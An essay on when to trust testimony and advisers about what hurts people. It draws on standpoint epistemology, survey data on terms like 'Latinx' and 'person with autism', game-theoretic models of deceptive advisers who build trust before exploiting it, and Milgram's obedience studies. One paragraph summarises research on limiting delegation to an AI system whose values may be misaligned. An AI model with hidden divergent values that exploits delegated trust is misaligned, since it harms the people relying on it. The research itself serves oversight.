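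Pearlman and Williams answer that a person who defers can still read about the subject, as long as she isn't looking for ways to undermine what she heard. The two pairs of philosophers largely agree on this case, since both would have the sign taken down the same day. They differ more over what she should do if her reading turns up non-binary people who like the mermaid. If she is giving weight to testimony, she can add theirs to what she has already heard, but if she has taken the matter as settled, she has to decide whether to reopen it.

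### Who gets asked

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint epistemology but thinks that people apply them badly. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he recalls that Helen, a journalist, had been planning a story but offered it to him because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. American immigration law had favoured skilled workers like his parents, whose income and education helped him into advanced classes and then university. If he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, he says, he and Helen probably would not have been on the phone together.

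Táíwò calls the resulting problem *elite capture*, in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources. The people most affected by an injustice are more likely to be in prison, out of work or without internet access, so they are seldom present when a newsroom or university decides to listen to "the most affected". Those who are present differ from them in systematic ways. They may honestly report that a phrase hurts people in seminars, but an organisation that hears mainly from professors will learn less about what happens in prisons.

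The custom of deferring to marginalised people has some justification. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) notes that activists and academics had long excluded them, and that including them brings in perspectives that others may lack. Táíwò concedes that deferring is often better than what people did before, and that the person they defer to may well know more than anyone else in the room. But he objects to treating who is in the room as fixed.

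His example of a better approach is Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in April 2014. Within a month, residents reported discoloured tap water with an alarming smell. The state's environmental agency, which employed fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. The residents had noticed the problem first, but they could not see or taste the lead and needed laboratory tests to prove the harm. They worked with outside scientists, gave their neighbours sampling kits, and showed that the agency was wrong. The official who oversaw the change was African American, like many of the people it poisoned, so a shared identity did not guarantee that officials would protect residents.

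Táíwò also doubts that suffering teaches people much, because pain can make them short-sighted and self-absorbed. Pearlman and Williams reply that trauma alone is no reason to disbelieve someone; if it were, listeners would have to discount what refugees say about war. Both points seem right. A refugee's account of what a bombing did to her deserves belief, but her experience may not tell her how a country should treat other refugees.

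### The wrong of disbelieving people

Pearlman and Williams offer the best defence of deference because they give both a moral reason for it and one based on knowledge. They say the owner has good grounds to believe the customer if the customer knows more about the subject, the owner has no strong evidence against the claim, and the customer's assurance deserves trust. If she still refuses to believe the claim, she either fails to credit the customer's knowledge or treats them as someone who cannot make moral claims on her. Refusing is worse when people have ignored members of the customer's group for generations.

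Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a listener to give someone less credence than they deserve. This injustice matters even to an agent who cares only about hurt, because a person who says "that hurt me" and is told "you're too sensitive" has a second reason to be upset.

Pearlman and Williams, like Howell, separate believing someone from acting as they ask. In one of their cases, a woman tells a friend that a teacher molested her at school. She once lied to this friend about a related matter, so the friend cannot be confident that she is telling the truth. The friend should still comfort her, and warn her if a film they are about to watch contains sexual violence. Similarly, the café owner can take down the sign while unsure whether it does any harm, because she would lose only a joke.

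The same reasoning is harder to apply when acting has greater downsides. *The Normative Demand for Deference in Political Solidarity* (Woods and Hobbs 2023) describes a professor with decades of job security whose younger colleagues, on insecure contracts, ask her to support a strike. She can't easily imagine their stress, which gives her a reason to distrust her feeling that the university treats people well. But a strike also affects students. Woods and Hobbs say that if her colleagues had asked her to break the strike for the students' sake, it would seem wrong for her to follow that advice without judging it for herself. It is hard to see why she shouldn't also judge for herself when they ask her to strike.

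Woods and Hobbs think deference has a further value even when the listener learns nothing. Like Thomas, they think bearing witness to what people have undergone shows those people a degree of respect. An owner who already knew all about toilet signs would still owe it to the customer to listen.

Nobody can believe every member of a group, however strong these reasons are, because members contradict one another. Bowman (2018), in *An Epistemology of Solidarity*, recommends *critical trust*, in which a privileged person starts by trusting people who experience the oppression but stays ready to revise that trust. She still has to choose among them, and Bowman asks whether she should be wary of whichever view is easiest for her to accept. Without that wariness, an owner who likes her mermaid could search until she found one non-binary person who liked it too, and start to build a runaway echo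 chamber.

Pearlman and Williams forbid that sort of search. They say that if one person's testimony conflicts with the group's consensus, the listener should suspend belief or perhaps follow the consensus. If there is no consensus, she must investigate further or use her own judgement. To follow this advice, the owner needs to know what non-binary people in general think, which she can't learn from one customer.

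### From private hurt to public guidance

Most people learn what a group thinks from a cultural authority, such as a campaigning organisation, a professional association or a style guide. Its verdict usually starts with individuals who say something hurt them. An organisation collects their reports and takes a position. A professional body consults the organisation and writes guidance, which employers and schools then turn into rules. This process can add knowledge, because an organisation can compare hundreds of cases, as Wood's group did with a few, and can speak for people who would be afraid to complain. But the process can also lose information at every stage.

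People who do not mind something rarely write to say so. Suppose a term bothers 1,000 of a group's 10,000 members. If 20% of those 1,000 complain to an organisation, and 1% of the other 9,000 write to defend the term, the organisation will receive 200 complaints and 90 defences. Complaints will make up about 69% of its letters, although the term bothers only 10% of the group. Some people who mind a great deal may also stay silent because they are afraid or have never heard of the organisation.

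When an organisation takes a position on behalf of an affected group, it replaces the group's range of feeling with a single view. Its active members may also be younger or better educated than the people they speak for. A professional body tends to consult organisations it already knows. If three of them agree, that may be only because they read the same letters or copied one another.

Guidance also has to be short, so it loses detail. "Some older members find this term painful when strangers use it" may become "avoid this term", which leaves out who minds, how much, and in what setting. In a training course, it may then become "this term is offensive". Friedersdorf's sheet of microaggressions made claims of this last kind. Guidance can also become outdated, since people's feelings about a term may change faster than committees revise manuals.

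### "Latinx"

In Spanish, "Latino" can mean a man or a mixed group. "Latinx" replaces the gendered ending so that the word covers women and non-binary people equally. Its use spread in the United States in the 2010s, and universities, companies and some public bodies adopted it. The seventh edition of the American Psychological Association's *Publication Manual* (2020) advises authors to use the terms their research participants use. If authors are not working directly with the population, it suggests they explain their choice or pick a more inclusive term such as "Latinx".

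The Pew Research Center twice surveyed national samples of Hispanic adults about the word "Latinx" and published the results in *About One-in-Four U.S. Hispanics Have Heard of Latinx, but Just 3% Use It* (2020) and *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019, but Only 4% Use It* (2024).

| | December 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic adults in the sample | 3,030 | 5,078 |
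| Had heard of "Latinx" | 23% | 47% |
| Used it to describe themselves | 3% | 4% |
| Of those who had heard of it, thought people should not use it for the whole group | 65% | 75% |

Awareness doubled in four years, but use hardly changed. In 2023, 52% of Hispanic adults preferred "Hispanic" as the term for the group, 29% preferred "Latino" and 2% "Latinx". The 75% figure applies only to people who knew the word, so about 35% of all Hispanic adults had heard of it and rejected it for general use. In 2019, 14% of Hispanic women aged 18 to 29 used the word, compared with 1% of men the same age. A university adviser might therefore hear it often and overestimate how common it was elsewhere.

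*Democrats fall flat with 'Latinx' language* (Politico, 2021) reported a poll that came closer to measuring hurt than a question about dislike would. The polling firm Bendixen & Amandi asked 800 Hispanic voters about the word, and 40% said it bothered or offended them at least a little. Some may have been reacting to a word they seldom heard, and being bothered a little is a mild complaint. But the poll suggests that a company that switched to "Latinx" to avoid giving offence could have offended more people than before.

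These polls cannot show whether "Latino" hurts non-binary people, whom "Latinx" was partly meant to include. If 1% of Hispanic adults are non-binary, Pew's larger sample would have contained only about 50 of them. A word that everyone else likes can still badly hurt a small minority. So supporters of "Latinx" may be right about non-binary people, though they would be wrong to say that Hispanic people in general want the word.

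Organisations that represent the group have disagreed too. In December 2021 the League of United Latin American Citizens, a large and long-established civil rights organisation, decided to drop "Latinx" from its official communications. An agent who consulted only that organisation would have received different advice from one who consulted a university's diversity office. The surveys favour "Hispanic" or "Latino" for a general Hispanic audience, but they are not relevant when writing to one person who uses "Latinx".

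### "Person with autism"

Guidance on disability long favoured *person-first* language, such as "person with autism", over *identity-first* language, such as "autistic person". The idea came partly from disabled people. In 1974 people with intellectual disabilities in Oregon, tired of the labels others gave them, formed the organisation People First. Professional bodies, including the APA in its manual, later recommended person-first language for disabilities in general.

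Some autistic people objected to person-first language. In *Why I dislike "person first" language* (1999), the autistic activist Jim Sinclair argued that autism is not separate from the person, and that people who insist on separating the two imply that autism is bad. The professionals had taken advice that suited one group of disabled people and applied it to another.

Later surveys showed that professionals and autistic people could differ widely over which terms they preferred. *Which terms should be used to describe autism?* (Kenny, Hattersley and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 3,470 people in Britain, including about 500 autistic adults. People could endorse more than one term. Among the autistic adults, 61% endorsed "autistic" and 28% endorsed "person with autism", compared with 38% and 49% of professionals. *Preferences for identity-first versus person-first language in a US sample of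 autism stakeholders* (Taboas, Doepke and Zimmerman, 2023) surveyed 728 people and found that 87% of the autistic adults preferred identity-first terms.

*'Autistic person' or 'person with autism'?* (Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren, 2023) found that most respondents in the Netherlands preferred person-first language: 68% of 1,026 autistic adults and 83% of 286 parents. This is the opposite of what the other surveys found, so those surveys don't establish that everyone should now say "autistic person". The phrases may sound different in Dutch, the campaign for identity-first language may have had less influence there, or the samples may have differed. None of these surveys drew its participants at random from all autistic people, and people who cannot easily fill in a questionnaire had little chance to take part.

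The surveys mostly measured preference, so they do not show that "person with autism" hurts everyone who prefers another term. Still, British professionals who relied on the older guidance were using a term that most autistic adults in the survey did not endorse, which they could have learned by asking. In the seventh edition of its manual, the APA accepts both forms and advises authors to follow the preferences of the people they are writing about. This guidance is less convenient than a single rule, but it does not hide the disagreement over terms.

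### When a spokesperson's word is good evidence

A spokesperson's word is good evidence of what members feel when the spokesperson would probably have said something different if members had felt differently. For that, the spokesperson needs some way of finding out what members feel. An organisation that surveys its members, or runs a helpline that all sorts of people call, is in a better position than one whose staff consult their friends. It also helps if members can contradict the spokesperson in public or vote them out, and if the claim is specific. A listener can check a claim like "a third of the people who call us mention this", unlike "our community finds this harmful".

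Even then, the spokesperson knows most about the kinds of people the organisation hears from. Pearlman and Williams say that a listener should believe a well-off Black colleague about racism in the offices where she works, without assuming that all Black people have had the same experiences. The café owner can apply this to an organisation by asking who its members are.

A spokesperson needs much less evidence to warn that some members mind a phrase than to say that nobody does. A few sincere reports are enough for the warning. But a spokesperson who says that nobody minds can miss a minority, just as the lecturer who consulted a few friends did. If 5% of members mind the phrase, the spokesperson would have to ask 59 members at random to have a 95% chance of finding one who does. A warning that *most* members mind needs much the same kind of evidence as a claim that nobody does, and spokespeople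 often go from saying "some" to saying "most" without collecting any more.

Even a spokesperson who is right about the group cannot settle what one member feels. A Dutch teacher who said "person with autism" would be using the form preferred by about two in three of the adults surveyed. She should use it when she writes to all the parents, but ask the individual pupil which term he prefers.

A spokesperson can be unrepresentative without bearing any ill will. The people who promoted "Latinx" wanted to include others, and those who promoted "person with autism" wanted to stop people treating a disability as the whole of a person. Selective complaints, small circles of acquaintance and short guidelines can lead to a mistaken verdict even if everyone involved is honest. An agent needs evidence about what an adviser knew and did before accusing them of bad faith. There was such evidence in Flint,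 where, according to Táíwò, the state agency brought its figure for lead within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples.

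## How advice works when the adviser may want harm

The people of Flint would have drunk the same lead if the agency had left out those two samples by accident. But anyone deciding whether to believe the agency's next report needs to know whether the omission was deliberate, because a hostile adviser can choose where to mislead, while a mistaken one goes wrong wherever the subject is difficult.

Suppose a newcomer to an office relies on Ross, a long-serving colleague, to tell her what upsets the people there, and asks him 100 questions in a year. On 95 of them, a wrong answer would cause a moment's awkwardness, which counts as 1 unit of hurt. On the other five, it would cause serious distress, which counts as 50. Ross gets 90 answers right. If his ten errors fall at random, they will cause about 35 units of hurt on average. If he wants people to suffer and gives wrong answers to all five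 serious questions, his ten errors will cause 255 units, about seven times as much. He is 90% accurate in both cases, so the newcomer can't judge the danger from his accuracy alone.

Soares (2023), in *Enemies vs Malefactors*, argues that communities worry too much about whether the people who harm them are malicious. His main example is the financier Sam Bankman-Fried, whose former supporters disagreed over whether he had cynically exploited them or was well-meaning but reckless. Soares suspects that most people who exploit a community never form a malicious plan, even in private, because they tell themselves their conduct is justified. He reserves "enemy" for people with explicit ill intent and calls anyone who leaves a pattern of harm a "malefactor". In his view, a community should protect itself from malefactors without first settling what they intended.

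This is good advice once there is a pattern. If Ross's answers have hurt five people, the newcomer should stop relying on him, whatever his motives. But if she has seen only a few of his answers, knowing his motives would help her predict the rest. One commenter on Soares's essay suggests that mistakes are probably honest if they stop when someone corrects them, and probably not if they resist correction and keep pushing events in the same direction. Another recalls a racing cyclist who accepted a drink from a rider on another team and threw the bottle into a ditch. The cyclist had misunderstood the sport's norms, and behaved much better after someone talked to him. Correcting Ross would likewise improve his answers if he is honestly mistaken, but if he is hostile, it would only teach him which lies the newcomer can detect.

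Economists' models of hostile advice fit Soares's point fairly well, because they describe advisers by the outcomes those advisers steer towards. A man who has convinced himself that his rival enjoys being teased may mislead people on the same occasions as a man who knows she hates it.

### How suspicion weakens a clearance

Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 30% chance that a joke she wants to make would be harmful, and she asks Ross about it. If he is honest, he is right 90% of the time. If he is hostile, he always says the opposite of the truth. Let *h* be the probability that he is hostile. He will clear a harmful joke if he is honest and mistaken, or if he is hostile, which has a probability of 0.1(1 − *h*) + *h*. He will clear a harmless joke only if he is honest and right, which has a probability of 0.9(1 − *h*). By Bayes' rule, the chance of harm after a clearance is

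P(harm | clearance) = 0.3(0.1 + 0.9*h*) / [0.3(0.1 + 0.9*h*) + 0.7 × 0.9(1 − *h*)].

For example, if *h* is 0.1 and Ross judges 1,000 such jokes, he will clear 57 of the 300 harmful ones and 567 of the 700 harmless ones. So 57 of his 624 clearances, or 9.1%, will be wrong.

| Probability that Ross is hostile | Chance of harm after a clearance | Chance of harm after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 79.4% |
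| 0.1 | 9.1% | 64.6% |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | 42.2% |
| 0.5 | 34.4% | 26.0% |

Even a 10% chance that Ross is hostile doubles the risk that remains after a clearance. Suspecting him of ignorance would matter much less. If there were a 30% chance that he was merely guessing, the risk after a clearance would be 10.8%, compared with 20.1% if there were a 30% chance that he was hostile.

Ross's advice becomes worthless when he is as likely to clear a harmful joke as a harmless one. At that point his average accuracy, 0.9(1 − *h*), is one half, so *h* is 4/9, or about 44%. Whether he then clears the joke or warns against it, the chance of harm stays at 30%. If an honest Ross were right only 70% of the time, his advice would become worthless at a 29% chance of hostility.

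The limit of four ninths may seem high. It applies to a single question, or to a series of equally serious ones. If Ross saves his lies for the questions that matter most, his advice can do more harm than good even when he is right well over half the time.

### Why an enemy's advice cannot simply be reversed

When the probability that Ross is hostile is 0.5, a clearance from him makes harm more likely than it was before he spoke. The newcomer still can't rely on doing the opposite of what he advises, because once Ross notices that she is reversing his advice, he can mislead her by telling the truth. If hostile people lied every time, reversing their advice would work, and an adviser she knew to be hostile would be her best guide.

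Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, illustrates this with a story from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or the dreadful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick to keep him off that road, so he takes it and walks into the ambush.

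Crawford's general argument concerns *equilibrium*, a situation in which each side is doing the best it can given what the other is doing. Suppose an enemy's messages contained information in equilibrium. The listener would use it to do better, and because the two sides want opposite things, the enemy would do worse. He would therefore prefer to send messages with no information. So in equilibrium his messages are uninformative and the listener ignores them.

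If the newcomer is certain that Ross is hostile, he does best to lie at random half the time. If she thinks the probability is 0.5, a hostile Ross should tell the truth one time in ten, which makes his average accuracy (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5. Against a calculating enemy, the chance of harm after a clearance therefore stays at 30% once *h* passes 4/9. The 34.4% in the table applies only to an enemy who always lies.

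Economists call messages like these *cheap talk* because the speaker loses nothing by sending them, whether they are true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed cheap talk from an informed speaker whose aims may partly match the listener's. Suppose a remark about a colleague, Dana, would cause her between 0 and 100 units of hurt, with every value equally likely. The newcomer wants to be exactly as careful as the hurt warrants. Dana's protective friend knows the true figure but wants the newcomer to be 10 units more careful than that. If the newcomer believed whatever figure the friend gave, the friend would add 10 to the true one. If the newcomer learned to subtract 10, the friend would add 20, and so on.

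A rougher answer can still be honest. Suppose the friend says only "under 30" or "over 30", and the newcomer responds with the midpoint, 15 or 65. If the true figure is 30, the friend would like 40 units of care, which is equally far from both, so neither answer is better for the friend. If the true figure is lower, the friend prefers to say "under 30", and if it is higher, "over 30", so the friend tells the truth either way. If the friend wanted 25 or more units of care above the true figure, no such division would work and the newcomer would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that in this kind of model the speaker reveals only which interval the truth lies in, and can convey more information when the two sides' aims are closer. An adviser with a known leaning may therefore deserve more trust when giving a rough answer than a precise one.

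People are more honest and more trusting than the theory predicts. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it, and a receiver then tried to choose the same number. In one version, the sender did best if the receiver chose a number two higher than the true one. According to the theory, receivers should have ignored the messages and always chosen 3. The senders did exaggerate, but their messages still rose with the true number, and the receivers believed them too much. So the newcomer can probably learn something from a partisan adviser, but she is likely to trust the adviser too much.

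### Telling the truth until it matters

Usually the newcomer won't know whether Ross is an enemy and will have to judge by what he does. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) models a listener deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. In each round, the adviser knows the truth about some question and sends a message. The listener acts on it, finds out whether it was true, and revises her opinion of him. A friend always tells the truth, so a single lie reveals an enemy. Some rounds matter more than others, and as Crawford summarises the result, an enemy also tells the truth until a lie would gain him enough, then uses the trust he has earned to deceive her.

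A two-round example shows why. The newcomer thinks there is a 20% chance that Ross is an enemy. She first asks whether Dana minds people borrowing her mug, which has a stake of 1, and will later ask whether she may mention Dana's late husband in a speech, which has a stake of 10. Without advice, she would think both answers to each question equally likely. An enemy's gain in each round is the stake multiplied by the square of the probability she gives to the false answer, so he gains the whole stake if she is certain of the false answer and a quarter of it if she is undecided.

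Suppose she expects even an enemy to tell the truth about the mug, and so believes whatever Ross says about it. If he lies, he gains 1, but she discovers the lie and ignores him when she asks about the speech. She is then undecided about the speech, which gains him another 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, for a total of 3.5. If he tells the truth about the mug, he gains nothing at first, but she remains 80% confident that he is a friend. He can then lie about the speech and gain 10 × 0.8² = 6.4. So an enemy does better by telling the truth about the mug, as she expected.

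That true answer should not make her trust Ross more, because a friend and an enemy would both have given it. Her suspicion should stay at 20%, however many such answers she gets.

The result changes if she asks about the speech first. Suppose she expects an enemy to lie at once. By lying, he gains 6.4 from the speech and 0.25 from the mug, or 6.65 in all. If he told the truth about the speech, he would gain only 0.4 from her remaining doubt and 1 from a later lie about the mug, or 1.4 in all. An enemy therefore lies immediately, so a true answer about the speech shows that Ross is a friend. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that Ross is an enemy, an enemy will certainly wait to lie until the second question if it matters more than about 2.6 times as much as the first.

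If an adviser's good record comes only from questions less important than the one the agent now wants to ask, it is still evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of good will. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how governments manage secret sources of intelligence, note that in models of this kind advisers typically build trust early and exploit it later.

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested whether people guard against this. Each receiver got 20 messages from one sender and learned after each whether it was true. The fifth round counted at least five times as much as any other. In the main version, a fifth of the senders were computers that always sent true messages, and the rest were people who earned more when the receiver was further from the truth. About a quarter of these people told the truth four times and then lied in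 the fifth round. This earned them more than the other strategies the researchers observed. Most receivers who had not yet seen a lie showed no caution in the fifth round.

The receivers had good reason to be cautious. Out of every 100 senders, 20 were truthful computers and about 20 were people using this tactic, so after four true messages the chance that the next was a lie was nearly 50%. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that many receivers knew human senders lied about half the time overall, and may have wrongly assumed that the chance was the same in every round. On that assumption, after four true messages there is only a 20% chance that the sender is human and a 10% chance that the fifth message is false.

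In Sobel's model friends are never wrong, which makes enemies easier to detect than they are in real life. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque study financial insiders and gurus whose private information is imperfect. Honest gurus sometimes make false predictions too, so a dishonest one can mislead investors repeatedly without the public ever being certain that he is dishonest. Suppose the newcomer is 80% confident that Ross is a friend, and that friends give wrong answers 10% of the time and enemies 50%. One wrong answer should raise the probability she assigns to his being an enemy from 20% to only 56%. An enemy who gives wrong answers just 10% of the time would have the same error rate as a friend, and could still do great damage by choosing which answers to falsify.

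Benabou and Laroque conclude that when nobody can easily verify what insiders say, restricting their trading may be necessary. This reduces the motive to lie, so nobody has to identify the liars. Similarly, the newcomer can avoid asking people who stand to gain from the harm. If Ross wants Dana's job, the newcomer should ask someone other than Ross whether Dana can cope with harsher criticism.

Someone who heeds a warning seldom learns whether it was true, so the newcomer may know how often Ross warns her but not whether he warns her about the right things. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) studies people whose past messages or actions are visible but whose circumstances at the time are not. It shows that a patient person can still earn a reputation for speaking or acting in the right circumstances, provided that doing so suits them better than any other way of producing the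 same mix of messages or actions. Pure cheap talk doesn't meet this condition, but adding a small penalty for lying can be enough. A conscience might supply that penalty, but an enemy who enjoys deceiving people faces no such penalty. The newcomer therefore shouldn't take a sensible-looking mix of warnings and clearances as a sign that Ross is honest.

### Starting with small stakes

If an enemy will wait for an important question, the newcomer might catch him by raising the stakes so slowly that waiting doesn't pay. Kreps (2018), in *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, works out how slowly she would have to go. In his model, Alice decides in each round how much to entrust to Bob, and stops dealing with him the first time he treats her badly. An evil Bob gains *B* for each unit of stake when he treats her badly, and loses 1 for each unit when he treats her well. He values a gain in the next round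 at a fraction δ of the same gain now. If he waits one round, he has to treat her well in the meantime, and the gain he is waiting for is worth less to him because it comes later. He will therefore strike now if

next stake / present stake < (*B* + 1) / (δ*B*).

If *B* is 4 and δ is 0.9, the limit is about 1.39. Alice can then raise the stakes by just under 39% a round, and this Bob will still treat her badly in the first round, when it harms her least. After about seven increases, the stakes would be ten times as high. If he enjoys harming her more, so that *B* is 20, she can raise them by only about 17% a round, and a tenfold rise takes about fifteen rounds. In the example of the mug and the speech, the enemy waited because the stakes rose tenfold at once.

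The method works less well for advice than for many other dealings because it relies heavily on evil Bob's dislike of treating Alice well, and Ross may be happy to tell the truth about mugs. If he loses nothing by being honest on small matters, and δ is still 0.9, the newcomer can raise the stakes by only 11% a round, so a tenfold increase takes about 22 rounds. An enemy with unlimited patience could wait out any increase.

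Alice must also keep to her schedule. Once Bob has treated her well for several rounds, she will want to trust him with something important straight away, and if he expects this, he will wait for that chance. Kreps assumes that she can commit to the schedule in advance, but accepts that readers may doubt this.

The newcomer also may not find out that Ross lied about a small matter, because people often hide minor hurts. And her tests of Ross can hurt Dana, whereas Alice bears the harm from her own tests. A safer test is for the newcomer to ask Ross a serious question whose answer she already knows. If Ross is an enemy and believes she will act on his answer, he has a strong reason to lie, but nobody suffers if he does.

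Small stakes can also protect the person who reveals what hurts her. Dana takes a risk when she tells an acquaintance what hurts her, because he could use it against her if he is cruel. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a similar problem, in which the informed person's aims are known but the listener may be biased. When the possible conflict is large and the listener's reputation is poor, the equilibrium that is best for everyone begins with small stakes and raises them over time. The greater the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow.

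In this model, small stakes give a biased listener a reason to behave well for longer, so that she keeps receiving information, instead of forcing her to reveal herself at once. The informed person prefers this because even a biased listener makes better decisions with the truth than with no information. That is plausible for a manufacturer advising a retailer, one of the paper's examples, but less so for Dana. She gains nothing by confiding in someone who wants to hurt her, so she has more reason to want an enemy to reveal himself early, as in Kreps's model.

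Besides limiting the stakes, an agent can limit the kinds of decision she hands over. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) examine when a person should delegate to an AI system whose values may differ from hers. They prove that she should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she would agree with the system's preferences after learning its beliefs and values. But she can rationally delegate a particular kind of decision despite considerable disagreement, if the system knows more than she does or has better options. She can even rationally delegate to a system that tries to choose badly for her, as long as its worst option is better for her than her own best option. Similar reasoning applies to Ross. The newcomer could safely let him choose a condolence card for Dana from three that Dana's sister had already approved.

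### Advisers who hide the truth to avoid suspicion

Suspicion of bad advisers can also make good ones less honest. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A policy maker asks for her advice. If she advises against affirmative action, he will think she is more likely to be racist, because a racist would give the same advice. He may then discount her advice on other subjects. To keep her influence, she may recommend affirmative action against her own judgement. But if he knows that she would recommend it whatever she believed, he learns nothing from her recommendation.

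The same can happen with advice about hurt. Suppose a university asks a linguist whether its staff should stop using a certain phrase. She reads the evidence correctly 75% of the time, and it suggests that the phrase is harmless. The university is 80% confident that she cares about the students' feelings. If she doesn't care, she will call the phrase harmless whatever the evidence. The university expects her to report honestly if she does care, and it will later find out whether the phrase is harmful.

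| What the linguist says | What later turns out | University's confidence that she cares |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase is harmless | She was right | 75% |
| The phrase is harmless | She was wrong | 50% |
| The phrase is hurtful | She was right or wrong | 100% |

The adviser's reputation suffers if she says the phrase is harmless, even if she turns out to be right, and a false warning improves it. Morris proves that in every equilibrium in which the advice contains any information, the answer that suggests bad intent lowers the adviser's reputation and the safe answer does not, whatever the facts turn out to be. He also proves that if later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, her present advice contains no information.

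A well-trusted adviser can withstand much of this pressure. Suppose the linguist protects her reputation only so that the university will heed her advice on one later decision. By Morris's formulas, she will tell the truth unless that decision matters about 34 times as much as this one. If the university began only 30% confident that she cares, a later decision about 8.5 times as important would be enough to tempt her to lie. But advisers also want to keep their jobs, and Morris notes that his results about the first decision hold whatever the reason for protecting a reputation. Fear of dismissal could easily outweigh a linguist's wish to give accurate advice about one phrase.

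Morris's work builds on an argument by the economist Glenn Loury. People who share a community's values usually want to stay in good standing with it, so they avoid saying things that offend it. Those who say such things anyway are more likely not to share its values. Listeners then have reason to be suspicious, which gives sincere people another reason to keep quiet.

The pressure can also lead advisers to say that something hurtful is harmless. On a building site where the workers despise anyone they consider oversensitive, a foreman may say that a nickname is harmless even though he knows it hurts an apprentice, because he doesn't want to sound oversensitive himself.

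Sobel's enemy wants the listener to be wrong and has no favourite answer, so a friend can always tell the truth without arousing suspicion. Morris's bad adviser is known to favour one of the two answers, so giving that answer makes any adviser look bad, even when it is true. Together, the models suggest that minor questions are a poor way to tell good advisers from bad ones. When little is at stake, an enemy has reason to tell the truth, and a well-meaning adviser has reason to hide it to protect her reputation.

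Listeners may still have reason to consider an adviser's reputation. Morris points out that an uncaring adviser may sometimes give honest warnings to seem caring, and that listeners may learn whom to trust. Depending on the case, these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice from good advisers.

The university could avoid much of the problem by asking the linguist for evidence instead of an opinion. Morris's result depends on advisers having information they cannot prove, such as an expert's overall impression. If the linguist can show the university a survey of its students, the university can check her answer without judging her character. When only impressions are available, the university could collect them anonymously from several linguists. Anonymity would let linguists who care about the students say that the phrase is harmless without risking their reputations,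 but it would also remove any reason for the others to pretend to care.

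## Cases in which authorities vouched for harm, and who is to blame

If a linguist protects her reputation by calling a hurtful phrase harmless, she is partly to blame when the university's staff keep using it. Whether the staff are also to blame depends on what they believed and why. People have argued over the same question in three much graver cases. A scientist at Yale assured volunteers that the electric shocks they gave would do no lasting damage. Senior Nazi officials approved the murder of Europe's Jews in front of the man who would organise the deportations. Lawyers at the US Justice Department advised the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that its interrogators would not be committing torture.

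### The experimenter's assurance

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment on 40 men from around New Haven who thought they were helping with a study of memory. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who posed as another volunteer but was working for Milgram, and a rigged draw made the accountant the "learner". The learner sat strapped to a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist. The participant tested him on pairs of words and, for each wrong answer, pressed a switch that he believed gave the learner a shock, 15 volts stronger each time. The switches were marked up to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", but the learner received no shocks.

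The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told participants to treat silence as a wrong answer, and urged on anyone who hesitated with up to four set phrases, the last of which included "You have no other choice." Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450. Fourteen Yale students who had read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that 1.2% would.

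Before the shocks began, the learner asked about them, and the experimenter replied that they could be extremely painful but "cause no permanent tissue damage". He repeated this to any participant who asked about lasting injury. His assurance covered only injury, not pain, and participants afterwards rated the last shocks at 13.42 on average on a 14-point scale of painfulness. If a participant said that the learner wanted to stop, the experimenter answered that the participant must go on whether the learner liked it or not. So even a participant who believed everything the experimenter said would have thought he was causing severe pain to a man who could not leave. He also had some reason to doubt the assurance about injury, because the switches were labelled "Danger" and the man in the next room had gone quiet.

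Across Milgram's many variations, the average rate of full obedience was about 43%, according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*. Smeulers's *Milgram Revisited* (2020) describes a variation in which one experimenter wanted to continue and a second objected, and every participant stopped.

The experimenter also pressed people harder than Milgram's article suggests. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Brannigan, 2013) summarises archival research by the historian Gina Perry, who found that the experimenter urged one woman to continue 26 times. Such pressure can reduce blame even when the person knows what she is doing. Perry also spoke to Bill Menold, who had been unsure whether the shocks were real and went home very upset. He did not consult anyone independent about electric shocks until that night, when he talked to a neighbour who was an electrician.

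### Whether participants believed in the shocks

Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata compared the level of shock participants gave with how strongly they believed the learner was in pain, but Milgram did not publish the result. Perry and three colleagues reanalysed it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of 23 variations, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not.

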